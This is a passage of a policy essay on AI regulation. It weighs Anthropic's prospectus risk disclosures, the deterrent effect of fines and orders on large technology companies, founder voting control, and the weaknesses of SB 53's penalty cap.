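In one of its strongest warnings, quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic says that any safety incident, "regardless of fault or frequency, could prove significantly damaging to our business". It also says that regulation of the kind it supports could affect how and when it releases models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their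 contracts. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

The company's finances help explain this emphasis. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The maximum EU fine, based on its estimated 2026 turnover, would be about $1.5 billion, little more than 1% of that sum. A delayed release or the loss of a large customer could cost more and would be harder to budget for.

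Anthropic's prospectus is imperfect evidence of what the company fears. Lawyers write risk sections to protect the company from lawsuits, and they include remote dangers because leaving one out can be expensive. The space given to a risk doesn't show how much it worries the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company.

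Enforcement could discourage openness. Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. If that is true, a developer that publishes a worrying test result is more likely to be investigated than a rival that never ran the test. Regulators can correct this only by scrutinising less open companies at least as closely.

Investors may also have less influence than the stock-market argument implies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Shareholders who dislike a safety failure can sell, which lowers the share price, but they can't easily replace management. The same structure protects managers who delay a model for safety reasons from shareholders who want an earlier launch.

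### Are fines a cost of business?

The view that large companies treat fines as a cost of business has a good deal of support. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. That is far above any cap in the AI laws, except where a cap is a percentage of revenue and the company is among the very largest. Facebook's share price rose when the news broke, because investors had expected worse and the settlement ended the uncertainty about the amount.

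In the EU cases, WhatsApp, Apple and Meta all made changes rather than simply paying and carrying on, usually to meet an order's deadline or to head off a decision. The fine seems to have mattered mainly as a sign that the next one could be larger. On this evidence, investigations and orders prompt most of the visible changes, and they do so because a serious penalty could follow. OpenAI, for example, would have had less reason to comply with Italy's order if it could have ignored it without being penalised.

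The deterrence studies are consistent with this reading, since combinations of measures worked better than sanctions alone, but they don't establish it, because the effects were small and the combinations varied. SB 53 looks weak whether or not the reading is correct, because it has a low cap on fines and no power to order a test.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal that would fill both gaps, with a power to stop dangerous releases and penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with each violation. The proposal is partly self-interested, because a developer that expects to comply benefits commercially from heavy penalties for rivals that don't. Still, it shows that at least one frontier developer thinks a fixed $1 million cap is the wrong design.

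The orders against Apple and WhatsApp are limited as precedents for testing because anyone could check compliance by opening the App Store or reading WhatsApp's privacy notice. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran a biological-misuse test properly, so an order to test would need continuing access to records, or an outside examiner, to work as well.
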